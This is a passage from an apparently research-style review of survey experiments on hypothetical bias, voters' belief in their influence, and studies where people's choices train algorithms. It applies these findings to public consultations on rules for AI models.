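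The source of the money and the choice of participants could also affect the results. In the Ripken votes, the price equaled the $10 people had just received for coming, so they could treat it as the experimenter's money. That could have raised support in the binding votes and made the gap between them and votes with zero chance of being carried out look smaller. Card-show visitors may weigh such a purchase differently from students or a university's employees and friends. In one set of experiments that Poe and Vossler review, students in Northern Ireland voted against their assigned financial interests much more often than cadets at an American military academy did, a difference Poe and Vossler could not explain.

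### How much people overstate

Poe and Vossler cite three meta-analyses of hypothetical bias (List and Gallet, 2001; Little and Berrens, 2004; Murphy and colleagues, 2005) as evidence that people tend to overstate what they would pay, although occasional studies have found the opposite. But they object that most of the underlying studies used questions with no consequences, while people who answer a real survey often think it could influence policy. On this view, an average from those studies may exaggerate the bias in a consultation that people take seriously.

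In another large meta-analysis, which Carson and colleagues cite, survey values were somewhat lower on average than estimates based on people's actual behaviour. The two bodies of research don't necessarily conflict, because they compare different kinds of question with different kinds of behaviour.

The size of the bias varies widely, even among these experiments. In Quebec, people without a direct payment overstated by about a third, while students in the hypothetical recycling vote overstated by about 100%. At a price of $10, the hypothetical vote added 15 percentage points to support for the Ripken stub and 56 points to support for the Sanders stub. An organiser therefore can't correct for the bias by reducing every result by a standard amount.

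The bias can change which proposal looks more popular. In binding votes at $10, 46% supported the Ripken stub and 19% supported the Sanders stub, but in hypothetical votes the figures were 60% and 75%. Different people voted on the two stubs, so differences between the samples may explain some of the reversal. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that hypothetical votes rank proposals correctly.

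Comparisons within one survey may be more reliable. Vossler and colleagues note that in earlier research, hypothetical choices often overstated the total value of a good but valued its individual features about the same as real choices did. In Quebec, people without a direct payment overstated the value of the features too, but by broadly similar proportions. They valued an extra row of trees as much as about 280 extra metres of planting, compared with about 320 metres for people in the dice group. If the same held for AI rules, an advisory process might show fairly well whether people care more about accuracy or helpfulness, but estimate poorly how much inconvenience they would accept for either.

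### From ticket stubs to AI rules

Much of the bias in these experiments may come from people overlooking a payment that they don't expect to make. A vote on a rule for an AI model involves no such payment, but either outcome can have a downside. Adopting a rule against guessing leaves some questions unanswered, while rejecting it leads to wrong answers. People who don't expect the vote to matter could overlook either downside, so hypothetical votes might overstate or understate support for the rule.

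Researchers would also lack a reliable standard for judging which answers are honest. They don't know what a ticket stub is worth to each voter, so they treat the binding vote as honest because theory predicts honesty when a single yes/no vote meets certain conditions. Votes on AI rules often don't meet those conditions. A difference between binding and advisory votes would then show that the promise to carry out the result changed people's answers, but not which answers were more honest.

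Experiments with assigned values come closer to measuring honesty. Across four such studies of binding votes, Poe and Vossler found that 556 of 603 votes (92%) matched the person's financial interest, and most of the exceptions involved small sums. Vossler and Evans add that hypothetical and real votes rarely differ when researchers assign the values. They suggest that hypothetical bias may arise when people work out what something is worth to them, which they largely don't have to do when values are assigned. Many people would have to do this while answering questions about AI models, and they might do it more carefully if promised that their answers were binding.

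The people who vote on AI rules also decide for millions of others. The water booklets are a closer match for this than the ticket stubs, because the booklets went to strangers and the stubs went to the voters themselves. The booklet vote was also the one in which weak odds were not enough, and both explanations for that result could apply to AI. People may support a rule because it seems right, and they may hope that a strong vote will influence other companies or legislators even if this company ignores it. In either case, support could change gradually with the odds of adoption, so a developer that offered a small chance of adopting a rule might get different answers from one that promised to adopt it.

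## What surveys and real referendums show about belief in influence

In the ticket-stub and tree-planting experiments, the experimenters told most participants what would happen to their votes. People who answer an ordinary survey have to guess whether their answers will have any influence, so economists ask them what they believe, then compare the responses of those who expect influence with those who don't. An AI developer could do the same by adding one question to a vote on rules.

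### Asking people whether they will be heard

Most researchers measure belief in influence with a single rating question on a scale of two or more points. In an overview of these methods, Zawojska (2019) found only one study that asked about belief before the vote rather than after it.

Groothuis, Mohr and colleagues (2015), in *Payment and Policy Consequentiality in Contingent Valuation*, used the standard approach in a mail survey about water conservation in two mountain counties of North Carolina. They asked 591 people whether they would vote for a one-time tax, set at random between $5 and $150. Respondents then rated how far county policymakers would take the votes into account, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Support was 17% among people who chose 1, 43% at 2, 46% at 3, 73% at 4 and 46% at 5. Support neither rose steadily with the rating nor stayed level once people gave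 their votes any chance of counting.

People who chose 3 or more would pay $23 on average. The rest would pay $4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. The size of the tax made no clear difference to how the doubters voted. Groothuis and colleagues interpret the doubters' answers as protests, since someone who rejects a $5 tax as readily as a $150 tax is probably not objecting to the amount.

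In the experiments, people whose votes had no consequences tended to overstate their support, but these doubters seem to have understated theirs. Mohr, Groothuis and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring consequentiality*, suggest that people who don't expect to pay may say yes too easily, while people who don't expect the policy to follow may say no in protest, which could explain both results. Believers don't always report higher values than doubters. Zawojska, Bartczak and Czajkowski (2018), in *Disentangling the effects of policy and payment consequentiality and risk attitudes*, cite nine studies in which believers were willing to pay more than doubters, two that found no difference, and the Quebec tree-planting experiment, in which believers placed lower values on some features.

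### Why supporters may also be believers

Suppose 1,000 people vote on a rule for an AI model. Half support it, and belief in influence has no effect on anyone's vote. The supporters are more hopeful, so 80% of them expect the company to listen, compared with 60% of the opponents. Of the 700 people who expect the company to listen, 400 (57%) support the rule. Of the 300 who don't, 100 (33%) support it. An analyst would see a gap of 24 percentage points and might wrongly conclude that doubt makes people vote no.

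Trust in government could produce this pattern. Mohr and colleagues asked 737 people in the Appalachian region about a tax to manage stormwater, which washes road salt into streams. Of the 40% who had confidence in their county government, 78% thought the survey would have an effect. Someone who trusts the county to spend money well has a reason to support the tax whether or not she thinks the survey will have an effect. The order of the questions could matter too, because a person who has just voted no may justify it by saying that nobody will listen.

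The proposal itself can also change what people believe about their influence. In North Carolina, people shown a higher tax were less likely to think the county would take the votes into account. The survey assigned the tax amounts at random, so this difference can't come from people's trust or politics. Groothuis and colleagues reason that a higher tax leads people to expect fewer yes votes, and so a smaller chance that the survey will change policy. If so, a rating of belief partly measures how attractive the proposal looks.

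Economists try to separate belief from these other influences with an instrument, which is something that changes people's belief but has no other connection to their votes. For example, a company could flip a coin to decide which participants receive a letter from its chief executive promising to read the results. The coin flip would be a good instrument if the letter made people more confident of being heard without changing their opinion of the rules. Most surveys include nothing like this, so researchers have to look for a chance event that had the same effect.

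### Buying and selling wetlands

Vossler, Bergeron and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Gap Between the Willingness-to-Pay and Willingness-to-Accept*, used a survey for the government of Quebec that asked 1,048 people in early 2014 about protecting wetlands in the north of the province. Some voted on whether to pay a yearly tax to raise the protected share of the region from 14% to 35% or 50%. Others voted on whether to accept a yearly tax credit in exchange for giving up the same increase.

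People usually demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it. An earlier meta-analysis put the average ratio for environmental goods at about 6, and critics see such gaps as a sign that survey answers don't reflect stable preferences. In Quebec, the gap nearly vanished among people who thought the government was somewhat or very likely to take their votes into account. They would pay C$874 a year on average and accept C$1,033, a ratio of about 1.2. Ratios from other statistical models ranged from 1.0 to 1.2.

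These believers made up 23% of the sample, while 52% thought influence somewhat unlikely and 24% very unlikely. The researchers couldn't estimate a selling price for either group of doubters, because the share who accepted hardly changed as the offer rose from C$100 to C$1,500.

The result for believers comes from about 240 people, split between the two versions. The margin of error around the ratio of 1.2 runs from roughly 0.3 to 2.1, so believers might demand twice what they would pay, though probably not six times. Believers would also pay nearly three times as much as those who thought influence somewhat unlikely (C$874 against C$308). Incentive theory does not explain this difference if both groups thought they had at least some chance of influence, so people who valued the wetlands more may have been more hopeful about having influence.

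To check this, the researchers used the date of each response as an instrument. A provincial election was approaching, and people who answered later had less faith that their votes would count. The polling firm sent invitations in stages, so the date should have had little to do with how much someone valued wetlands. That assumption would fail if campaign news also changed people's views on developing the north, or if keen conservationists replied faster.

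With the instrument, the ratio was again about 1.0, but the estimate became too imprecise to be useful. The researchers also tested for hidden causes linking belief to votes and found no sign of any. This is fairly good evidence for the selling votes, but not for the buying votes, where the estimated correlation was −0.05 with a standard error of 0.81. Correlations can only run from −1 to 1, so the true figure could be almost anywhere in that range.

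### Believing in the policy and believing in the bill

A single rating question can combine two beliefs. Policy consequentiality is the belief that a survey may affect whether a project goes ahead, and payment consequentiality is the belief that one will have to pay for the project if it does. In theory, respondents must hold both beliefs for honesty to be their best strategy.

In interviews, Zawojska and colleagues asked 801 Polish adults to choose between wind, solar and biomass projects near their homes, each with a change in their electricity bill, or to keep things as planned. Respondents then rated separately how far they agreed that their choices would affect decisions about renewable energy and electricity prices. The two ratings had a correlation of only 0.4, so many people held one belief more strongly than the other.

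The researchers analysed the answers with a hybrid choice model. The model treats each belief as a hidden quantity that people's ratings measure imperfectly, and estimates how it relates to both their ratings and their choices. The method allows for people who tick a box carelessly or read the scale differently, but it doesn't randomise what people believe. If people who like wind farms also expect to be heard, an apparent effect of belief can be due to their liking for wind farms.

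People who believed more strongly that their answers would influence policy were less sensitive to cost and would pay more for every type of project. Believing more strongly that they would actually have to pay made people somewhat more interested in the projects but also more sensitive to cost. Zawojska and colleagues conclude that this belief about payment lowers what people would pay, but in their own simulations the two effects balanced out and the change in what people would pay was not significant.

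The model's hidden beliefs may reflect something other than belief in influence. Its coefficients imply that the hidden policy belief strongly affects people's choices but accounts for only about 6% of the variation behind their ratings of policy influence. A general enthusiasm for new energy projects could produce the same pattern. The model also fitted best when "I do not know" was placed below "I definitely disagree" on the rating scale. Researchers often drop "I do not know" answers or place them in the middle of the scale, so they may miss some of the strongest doubters.

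In the stormwater survey, Mohr and colleagues found that people who believed the survey would influence policy were more likely to support the plan, but believing they would have to pay made no significant difference. They suggest this may be because 83% of respondents expected their taxes to rise, which left few who didn't for comparison. They also tried four definitions of a believer, from a single policy question to a strict test that included payment, trust and concern about the problem. Believers would pay between $13.39 and $16.89 for a plan to cut salt levels by 10%, depending on the definition, but the differences were not significant. Under all four definitions, doubters' answers did not depend on how much salt the plan would remove. One question may therefore be enough to identify people who aren't engaging with a proposal, though not to explain why.

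People voting on AI rules similarly hold beliefs about both whether the company will adopt the result and whether the rule will affect them. A lawyer might expect the company to adopt a strict rule but use a different company's chatbot, so she doesn't expect the rule to restrict her. If she votes for it to rebuke the company, asking her only whether the company will listen would class her as a believer and miss that her vote is easy to cast because she doesn't expect to live with the result.

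### Telling people that their answers will be used

Researchers can avoid much of this confusion by giving different respondents different instructions. Kabaya (2021), in *Opposite impacts of policy and payment consequentiality treatments on willingness-to-pay*, split respondents into groups and added text about either the policy or the payment. According to Mohr and colleagues' summary, the policy text raised support and the payment text lowered it. This is better evidence than the Polish ratings that the two beliefs have opposite effects, because the researcher decided who read which text.

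Most other scripts have had small effects. Zawojska and colleagues describe two studies in which people would pay about the same however strongly the script stressed that their answers mattered. Czajkowski and colleagues found a very weak effect on how much people valued some features of a project. In another study, people who read such a script were more likely to choose one of the products than none. Groothuis and colleagues cite a donation survey in which people who read a script about consequences would give less than those who answered a purely hypothetical question.

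When a script has no effect on answers, people may not have believed it, or they may have believed it and seen no reason to answer differently. Researchers have to compare ratings of belief between the groups to tell which. Zawojska and colleagues wrote in 2018 that little was known about how to influence these beliefs. The Quebec wetlands survey suggests it can be difficult. Every participant learned that the environment ministry had paid for the survey and approved it, yet about three-quarters still thought the government was unlikely to take their votes into account. The survey had no comparison group that didn't receive this information, so we can't tell whether it persuaded anyone.

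A script can also change answers without changing belief in influence. Text about the government's plans may make an issue seem more urgent, and text about payment may remind people of a cost they had overlooked. Similarly, if a company told half its participants that it would adopt their rules, the promise might make them feel more influential, but it might also make them think the company was more trustworthy or the rules more sensible.

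### Surveys checked against real votes

A binding vote on the same question provides an outside check on survey answers. In November 2010, the town of Middleborough, Massachusetts, voted on a property tax increase to pay for open space, recreation and water protection. Vossler and Watson (2013), in *Understanding the consequences of consequentiality*, had asked registered voters the same question in an advisory survey before the vote. Supporters of the tax had kept the proposal quiet to avoid opposition, and only 6% of people surveyed before the press covered it knew a referendum was coming. The researchers later confirmed which respondents had voted.

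The table shows results from a presentation of the study *The role of consequentiality in the external validation of stated preference methods*. Doubters are respondents who chose the lowest of five ratings for how much officials would take the survey into account.

| Group | People | Voted yes |
|---|---|---|
| Town referendum | 8,166 | 53.5% |
| Everyone surveyed | 478 | 50.7% |
| Believers | 370 | 57.4% |
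| Doubters | 91 | 25.6% |

The full survey came close to the result for the whole town, but it understated support by 9 to 11 percentage points in three of the six precincts. Among respondents who believed their answers could have influence, support did not differ significantly from the real vote in any precinct. Vossler and Watson take this as evidence that surveys can measure support accurately if researchers account for this belief.

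But the doubters also voted in the real referendum, so comparing the believers' survey answers with the whole town's vote compares different groups. If the believers voted exactly as they had answered, about 38% of the doubters must have voted yes to bring the total to 53.5%. The doubters would then have understated their support by about 12 points in the survey, but they would still have been more likely than the believers to be genuine opponents. The margin of error on that 38% is about 20 points either way, so the doubters could either have answered the survey honestly or have voted just as the believers did. An organiser who discarded doubters' answers to remove protest votes could be discarding real opposition.

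The surveys also differ on how much belief is enough. In Middleborough, the dividing line was between the lowest rating and all the others, as incentive theory predicts. In North Carolina, it was one step higher, and in the Quebec wetlands survey, only people who thought influence was at least somewhat likely gave usable answers about compensation. These scales don't measure probabilities, so a 2 in one survey may mean the same as a 3 in another. But *Re-examining empirical evidence on contingent valuation* (Zawojska and Czajkowski, 2015) cites an experiment with assigned values in which people also departed from their own interests more often as the chance of a binding vote fell from 25% to 10% and 1%.

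Zawojska and Czajkowski reviewed the comparisons between surveys and real referendums and found that all but one supported the accuracy of surveys. Some of these matches depend on how researchers counted the undecided. Suppose 45% of respondents say yes, 35% say no and 20% are undecided. Researchers would predict 45% support and a defeat if they counted all the undecided as no, but 53% and a win if they counted only 60% of them as no. Earlier studies used both methods.

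Publicity is another problem because people who have followed a campaign may already have made up their minds, so their survey answers would match their votes whether or not they thought the survey mattered. The review found only two studies that avoided this problem and whose respondents could have expected to have influence. Those criteria exclude Vossler and Kerkvliet's 2003 comparison of hypothetical and actual votes, among others. One is the Middleborough study. The other is a 2006 study by Robert Johnston, in which the survey determined whether the community would hold a referendum at all. He found no significant difference between the survey and the later vote. This is encouraging for consultations that clearly affect what happens next, though people might have answered the same way if the survey had decided nothing.

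All these votes concerned taxes or other payments. Votes about other people may be a closer match for votes on how an AI model should behave. According to MIT News, between 1970 and 2003 many Swiss municipalities let citizens vote on which immigrants to naturalize. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) asked survey respondents to judge hypothetical immigrants, then compared the characteristics that affected their choices with those that had affected the real votes.

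The most accurate format showed two immigrants side by side. Hainmueller and colleagues found that its estimates of how much each characteristic mattered were, on average, within 2 percentage points of the effects in the real votes, even though respondents' answers could not affect anyone's citizenship. The real votes had also involved preferences that people might want to hide from a researcher. Hainmueller and Hangartner had earlier found that immigrants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 40% less likely to gain citizenship than otherwise similar applicants.

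The survey matched the real votes on the differences between applicants, not on the overall share that voters accepted, and other survey formats matched the votes less closely. This match fits the evidence from the tree-planting experiment that people without a financial stake can still show which features they value most, even if they overstate how much they would pay. People who compare two chatbot replies might therefore reveal which qualities they prefer even if they don't expect to influence the model. The Swiss study didn't vary whether respondents thought their answers mattered, so it can't show whether promising them influence would have brought the survey closer to the real votes or further from them.

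## Experiments in which people's choices train an algorithm

Votes on taxes, wetlands and citizenship each settle one matter, whereas an algorithm trained on people's choices goes on to make similar choices for others. This is closer to what happens when the public helps decide how an AI model should behave. Researchers in St. Louis and Frankfurt told people that their choices in simple money games would train an algorithm. In St. Louis, people who knew about the training gave up money to make the algorithm fair. In Frankfurt, people chose more selfishly when they supplied only part of the training data. The Frankfurt result seems to contradict Chen and Schonger's experiments, in which people gave more to charity when their decisions were less likely to count.

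### Turning down money to teach an AI

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, neither player gets anything. Someone who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, gave each of 213 people 24 offers of a share of a $10 pot, half from an AI and half from other participants. The offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted anything below $4 as unfair. They told 110 people that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and told the other 103 nothing about training. In every round, the training group saw a picture of a webcam with the words "Offer used to train AI".

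The training group rejected more of the unfair offers (p = 0.01) but accepted fair ones about as often as the control group. Participants received 5% of their earnings from one randomly drawn round, so a person who rejected every unfair offer gave up 5 cents on average. The later session paid 15%, so an AI that had learned to offer $5 instead of $2 would earn that person an extra 45 cents if that round counted. People could therefore have rejected low offers just to earn more later.

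A second experiment removed that motive for some participants. Treiman and colleagues told 127 people that they would encounter the AI they trained, and told 107 that only other participants would. A control group of 101 again heard nothing about training. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group did, and the researchers found no difference between those two groups (p = 0.69). This time the training groups also rejected more of the supposedly fair offers, mainly those of $4.

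Personal gain therefore doesn't seem necessary for the effect. But people who trained an AI for others may have hoped that others were doing the same for them. They also had to guess how the AI would learn, because the researchers didn't tell them. Someone who thought the AI would learn to keep as much as possible had more reason to punish low offers than someone who thought it was already trying to be fair.

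The control group never saw the webcam picture, so the training group may also have behaved differently partly because they felt watched. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people who expected a researcher to review their use of AI advice followed the advice less and gave fewer correct answers, even though their pay depended only on their performance. Something similar could happen in a consultation that keeps reminding people that their answers will train a model.

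### Habit, instinct or attention

A person who rejects unfair offers only to train an AI should stop sacrificing money this way once the training ends. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, tested this as part of five studies, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. They invited participants to play again and told them their choices would no longer train anything. Those who had trained an AI the first time still rejected more unfair offers than those who had not. The researchers conclude that the behaviour had become a habit.

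Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, has given two accounts of participants' motives. After the 2023 experiments, Kool told TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, that participants in the first experiment had realised "it's worth it to give up a little bit of money now" to earn more later. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2024), Kool suggested that they might not be thinking about the future at all and "could just be taking the easy way out", by following a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The researchers hadn't asked participants about their motives.

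In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) tried to separate calculation from instinct with three experiments in which the AI would learn to respond to proposals instead of making them. A participant who expected to make proposals to the AI later could profit from accepting low offers, both by collecting the money now and by teaching the AI to accept low offers from her in the next session. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, which the researchers took as a sign of intuition.

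Earlier research gives this reading some support. *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* cites studies in which bad moods made people reject more unfair offers, while training in controlling emotions made them accept more. However, the 2025 design treats deliberation as a search for personal gain. Someone could also think carefully, decide that an AI should never accept an insulting deal, and make the same choices as a person acting on instinct.

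The most recent experiments suggest that people must at least pay attention to the fact that they are training an AI before it changes their behaviour. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, let some participants choose whether their data would train an AI for future players, and whether to read an explanation of how. Most agreed to the training, and most didn't read the explanation. Those who agreed without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, participants spent about as long reading a detailed explanation as a brief one, and their behaviour changed about as much.

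The people who chose to read may have been more conscientious or more concerned about fairness to begin with. Even so, the result suggests that putting a promise of influence in the small print is risky. If only a minority notices the promise, the organiser will collect two kinds of answer without knowing which is which.

The same three researchers ran all these experiments, always with the ultimatum game. They have found the effect many times, but experiments by other laboratories using other games would be a stronger test.

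### One trainer or a hundred

The St. Louis experiments compare people who know they are training an AI with people who don't. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) told all participants about the training and varied how much of the training data each person supplied.

Students at Goethe University Frankfurt earned money by completing five tedious tasks. The researchers then paired them, and one student in each pair, the decider, chose between two ways of dividing money in each of 30 rounds. In many rounds, one option paid the decider more and the other paid her partner more. The computer drew one round and paid both students accordingly. An algorithm trained on the decider's choices then predicted what she would choose in a 31st round and made that choice for her. That choice determined about half of the pair's pay from the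 games.

Each decider took part in one of four versions. The table shows how often deciders chose the selfish option when their interests conflicted with their partner's.

| Who trained the algorithm | Whose pay it decided | Deciders | Selfish choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decider alone | Her own pair's | 34 | 66% |
| The decider and 99 earlier participants | Her own pair's | 29 | 80% |
| The decider and one earlier participant | Both participants' pairs' | 34 | 80% |
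| The decider alone | Another pair's | 30 | 69% |

Deciders who supplied half of the training data were significantly more selfish than those who trained the algorithm alone (p = 0.010), and so were those who supplied 1% (p = 0.019). There was no detectable difference between the half and 1% groups, so sharing the training with one other person seems to have been enough to make deciders more selfish.

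Klockmann and colleagues used the last version to find out why. A decider who trained an algorithm for strangers had full responsibility for its choice but couldn't earn anything from it. If deciders were reacting to the loss of their own future earnings, they should have behaved like those who supplied 1% of the data. Instead they behaved like the sole trainers in the first version (p = 0.69). The researchers conclude that responsibility matters more than money, and that a large pool of training data gives people an excuse to be selfish.

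With about 30 deciders in each version, the estimates are rough. The true gap in selfishness between deciders who supplied all the data and those who supplied 1% could be between about 3 and 26 percentage points. The finding that money made no difference is even less certain, because removing the decider's earnings from the algorithm could have raised selfishness by as much as 15 points or lowered it by 10. The two versions in which deciders had almost nothing to gain from the algorithm provide better evidence. In these, deciders who supplied all the data were about 12 points less selfish than those who supplied 1%, with a margin of error of about 11 points.

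In three of the versions, the researchers also asked deciders to predict how selfishly an algorithm trained by others would choose. Deciders who expected more selfishness were more selfish themselves. Klockmann and colleagues report an exception for deciders who supplied only 1% of the data, and suggest that people who already feel powerless don't need to tell themselves that everyone else is selfish too. But the link between expectations and choices was still positive in that group, and the groups are too small to show that it was really weaker there. Deciders also made these predictions after choosing, so some may have been justifying what they had just done.

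Klockmann and colleagues recommend giving machines explicit ethical guidelines instead of just adding up many people's choices. A public vote on a model specification would produce such guidelines, but it could have the same problem as adding up choices, because it also spreads responsibility across many people.

### Consequences for strangers and for oneself

Responsibility for an algorithm seems to restrain people, but telling them that it would affect more people did not restrain them further in the companion study, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) used the same 30 rounds and again looked at those with a conflict of interest.

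| What the decider knew | Deciders | Selfish choices |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm would decide only for her own pair | 34 | 66% |
| Her choices would also help train an algorithm for a future pair | 34 | 68% |
| She would also get half of what that algorithm gave the future decider | 30 | 73% |
| She had an even chance of getting half of the future partner's pay instead | 31 | 48% |
| The algorithm would decide only for her own pair, but might swap her pay with her partner's | 32 | 58% |

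Just knowing about a future pair made no significant difference, and neither did receiving a share of the future decider's pay. Selfish choices fell significantly only when the decider might end up with the weaker player's share, from 73% to 48% (p < 0.001). Deciders in that condition also took longer over each choice, averaging 13.9 seconds rather than 9.9.

Some of this is self-interest, because a decider who might receive the partner's pay should want the partner to do well. Klockmann and colleagues argue that self-interest can't explain all of it, because a swap within the decider's own pair put more of her money at risk than a swap in the future pair, yet had a smaller effect (58% against 48%). However, this difference is no longer significant at the usual level once the researchers correct for the number of tests they ran.

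Both Frankfurt studies use the same 34 sole trainers as the comparison group. If those 34 were unusually generous, the effect of sharing the training would look larger than it is. Data from the other sole trainers make this somewhat less of a concern. When no swap was possible, 68% to 73% of their choices were selfish, still below the 80% among those who shared the training.

Two differences between the experiments may explain why people in St. Louis changed their behaviour for the sake of strangers and people in Frankfurt did not. The Frankfurt deciders all knew they were training an algorithm, so the information about a future pair added little, whereas the St. Louis control group had heard nothing about training. Fairness also cost much less in St. Louis, where participants received low offers and gave up a few cents by refusing them. The Frankfurt deciders profited from unfairness, in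 sessions that paid more than €13 on average.

### Which costs shrink with influence

Chen and Schonger's participants paid for their generosity only if their decision took effect. The Frankfurt deciders could lose money by being generous regardless of what the algorithm learned, because one of their own 30 rounds always counted. This difference explains much of why less influence led to more generosity in one experiment and less generosity in the other.

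The gain from making a generous choice can be written as

m − c + s × (r − k),

where s is the person's influence over the result, from 0 to 1. Being generous is worth m to her however much influence she has, and costs her c in the same way. A generous result is worth r to her and costs her k, but both count only in proportion to her influence. She makes the generous choice if the total is above zero.

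In Chen and Schonger's experiment, people lost no money on a gift that the experimenters shredded, so c was zero. Lowering the odds that a gift would go through reduced the expected loss but not the satisfaction of writing the gift down (m), so it could make people more generous but not less.

In Frankfurt, c was well above zero. Suppose a generous choice costs a decider €1 in her own round and another €1 if the algorithm copies it. Being generous herself is worth €0.60 to her, and being the person who makes the algorithm generous is worth €1.60. If she is the only trainer, a generous choice gains her €2.20 and costs her €2, so she is generous. If she supplies 1% of the data, it gains her about €0.62 and costs her €1.01, so she is selfish.

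The example works only because she cares more about teaching the algorithm than about making the same choice herself. If she cared only about how much money each person got, she would face roughly the same trade-off in the algorithm's round as in her own, so generosity would be worth the cost in both rounds or in neither, whatever her share of the training data. If she also felt a fixed duty to be generous, as in Chen and Schonger's account, a smaller share would make her *more* generous, because her total cost would fall. So the Frankfurt result requires a sense of responsibility that grows with influence.

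People's sense of responsibility may not shrink in proportion to their influence. Deciders who supplied half the training data still had a large say in what two pairs earned, yet they were as selfish as those who supplied 1%. Gustav Tinghög and colleagues found that people were less generous when voting in a group than when choosing alone, which also suggests that responsibility can fall faster than influence.

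The ultimatum game fits the same formula if rejecting a low offer counts as the generous choice. Rejecting the offer immediately cost a few cents (c) but brought some satisfaction from turning down an insult (m). For the control group, s was zero. Training added the value of a fair AI. Such an AI cost the trainer nothing if only others would meet it, and benefited her if she would meet it herself. In the 2025 version, training an AI to reject low offers could cost the trainer money later, but people still rejected low offers. Either they valued a fair AI more than the money, or they weren't making this calculation.

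| Setting | Unaffected by influence | Shrinks with influence | With less influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed gifts to charity | Satisfaction of writing down a gift | Cost to the giver, benefit to the charity | More generous |
| Frankfurt games | Pay from one of the decider's own rounds | Pay from the algorithm's choice, responsibility for it | More selfish |
| Ultimatum game | Money refused, satisfaction of refusing it | Effect on the AI's later behaviour | More willing to accept unfair offers |
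| Survey on AI rules | Time and effort, satisfaction and image | Living with the rule, responsibility for it | Probably more expressive and less careful |

The last row is a prediction, because nobody has run that experiment. A survey on AI rules doesn't pay people for selfish answers, so the increase in selfishness in Frankfurt may not carry over. The main incentive that stays the same is saving effort. Careless respondents save it whether or not the company uses the result, and they can excuse their carelessness by noting that 1,000 others are voting. People also give up less by answering expressively as their influence falls. One survey could therefore collect more admirable answers from some people and more careless answers from others.

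Promising that the result will bind the company should then affect a person who decides alone more than a member of a group. If the Frankfurt pattern held for rules, even cutting a panel from 100 people to two would not make its members feel as responsible as someone deciding alone. The gift experiments suggest a more gradual change with group size.

### From money games to recommendations and chatbots

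People also shape algorithms outside the laboratory, for example by choosing what to watch or read on a site that recommends similar content. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports an online experiment and survey in which people changed their choices when they thought this would improve their recommendations. Older participants, who might seem less aware of such systems, did so too. Some participants wanted to help the algorithm, while others wanted to hide information from it.

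This is more strategic behaviour than researchers found in the Quebec tree-planting votes, where few people in the group without direct payments said they had thought about how others would vote. But a person's recommendations depend heavily on her own choices, and she soon sees the results. Someone who rates a few replies among thousands for a language model has much less influence and may never notice its effect, so she has less to gain from answering strategically and less chance to learn which strategies work.

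In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people answered seven either-or questions so that a language model could make decisions for them in money games. In all five games, their partners made choices that lowered payoffs when they knew they were dealing with the AI. In 2023, Treiman and colleagues had found no difference between how people responded to an AI and to a person, though they showed both only as anonymous icons. The language-model study measured how people treat an AI that acts for someone else. It didn't test whether people answer the seven questions differently when they know their answers will steer the model, which is the comparison an AI developer would need.

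People who know they are training a chatbot don't always want to make it fair. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. These users had a lot of influence over Tay, could see the results at once, and risked very little. The ultimatum game gives participants few ways to sabotage an AI's training, because they can only accept or reject an offer. The fairness that people taught in St. Louis may partly reflect what the game allowed them to teach.

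### A distorted answer or a better one

Treiman and colleagues describe the change in behaviour as a problem for algorithms that try to learn people's unbiased preferences. It is a problem if the developer wants to know how people behave when they aren't training an algorithm. Suppose a woman would accept $2 from a $10 pot in her own life, but rejects it while training an assistant to negotiate for her. The assistant will then turn down deals that she would have taken.

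The same rejection may be the more useful answer for a developer who wants to know how an AI should treat people. Knowing about the training lets a participant consider whether an AI should offer people $2, and not only whether she wants the $2 herself. She can honestly want the money and still object to an AI making such offers. Similarly, a parent who swears at home might not want a school's chatbot to swear, and nobody would call the parent's instruction to the chatbot a distortion.

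The evidence that people were thinking about the policy is mixed. They rejected unfair offers as often when training an AI that only others would meet as when training one they would meet themselves, which fits their having a view about how an AI should behave. The change appeared only among people who read the explanation of how their data would be used, which also suggests some thought. But people kept rejecting unfair offers after the training stopped, when following a policy for the AI no longer gave them a reason to. They may have formed a habit, as the researchers believe, or worked out during the training what they considered fair and then applied it to themselves.

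It is unclear which version of the Frankfurt experiment shows people's real preferences. A developer could treat the sole trainers' choices as a considered view, because they accepted their responsibility, or treat the choices of people who supplied 1% of the training data as more natural, because that is closer to how companies usually train AI. The deciders who might receive the weaker player's pay have the best claim to impartiality, because they took the most time over their choices and their position resembles John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose rules for a society without knowing their place in it. But they were also protecting themselves against a loss, which a person can do without holding any view about fairness.

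Researchers could learn more by asking participants afterwards, with no money at stake, how they think the AI should behave, and by letting them revise the choices that trained it. If participants kept the rejections they made in training, that would suggest the change reflected a considered view. If they wanted to reverse them, that would suggest habit, anger or the effect of a webcam on the screen.

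## What citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls show about binding mandates

People in the St. Louis and Frankfurt experiments made their choices alone, in seconds. Members of a citizens' assembly may spend months on one contested issue, and some governments have promised to adopt the members' decisions. Assemblies therefore show how people use real power over questions of value. They are a poor test of whether that power changes people's answers, because assemblies with different mandates also differ in topic and country.

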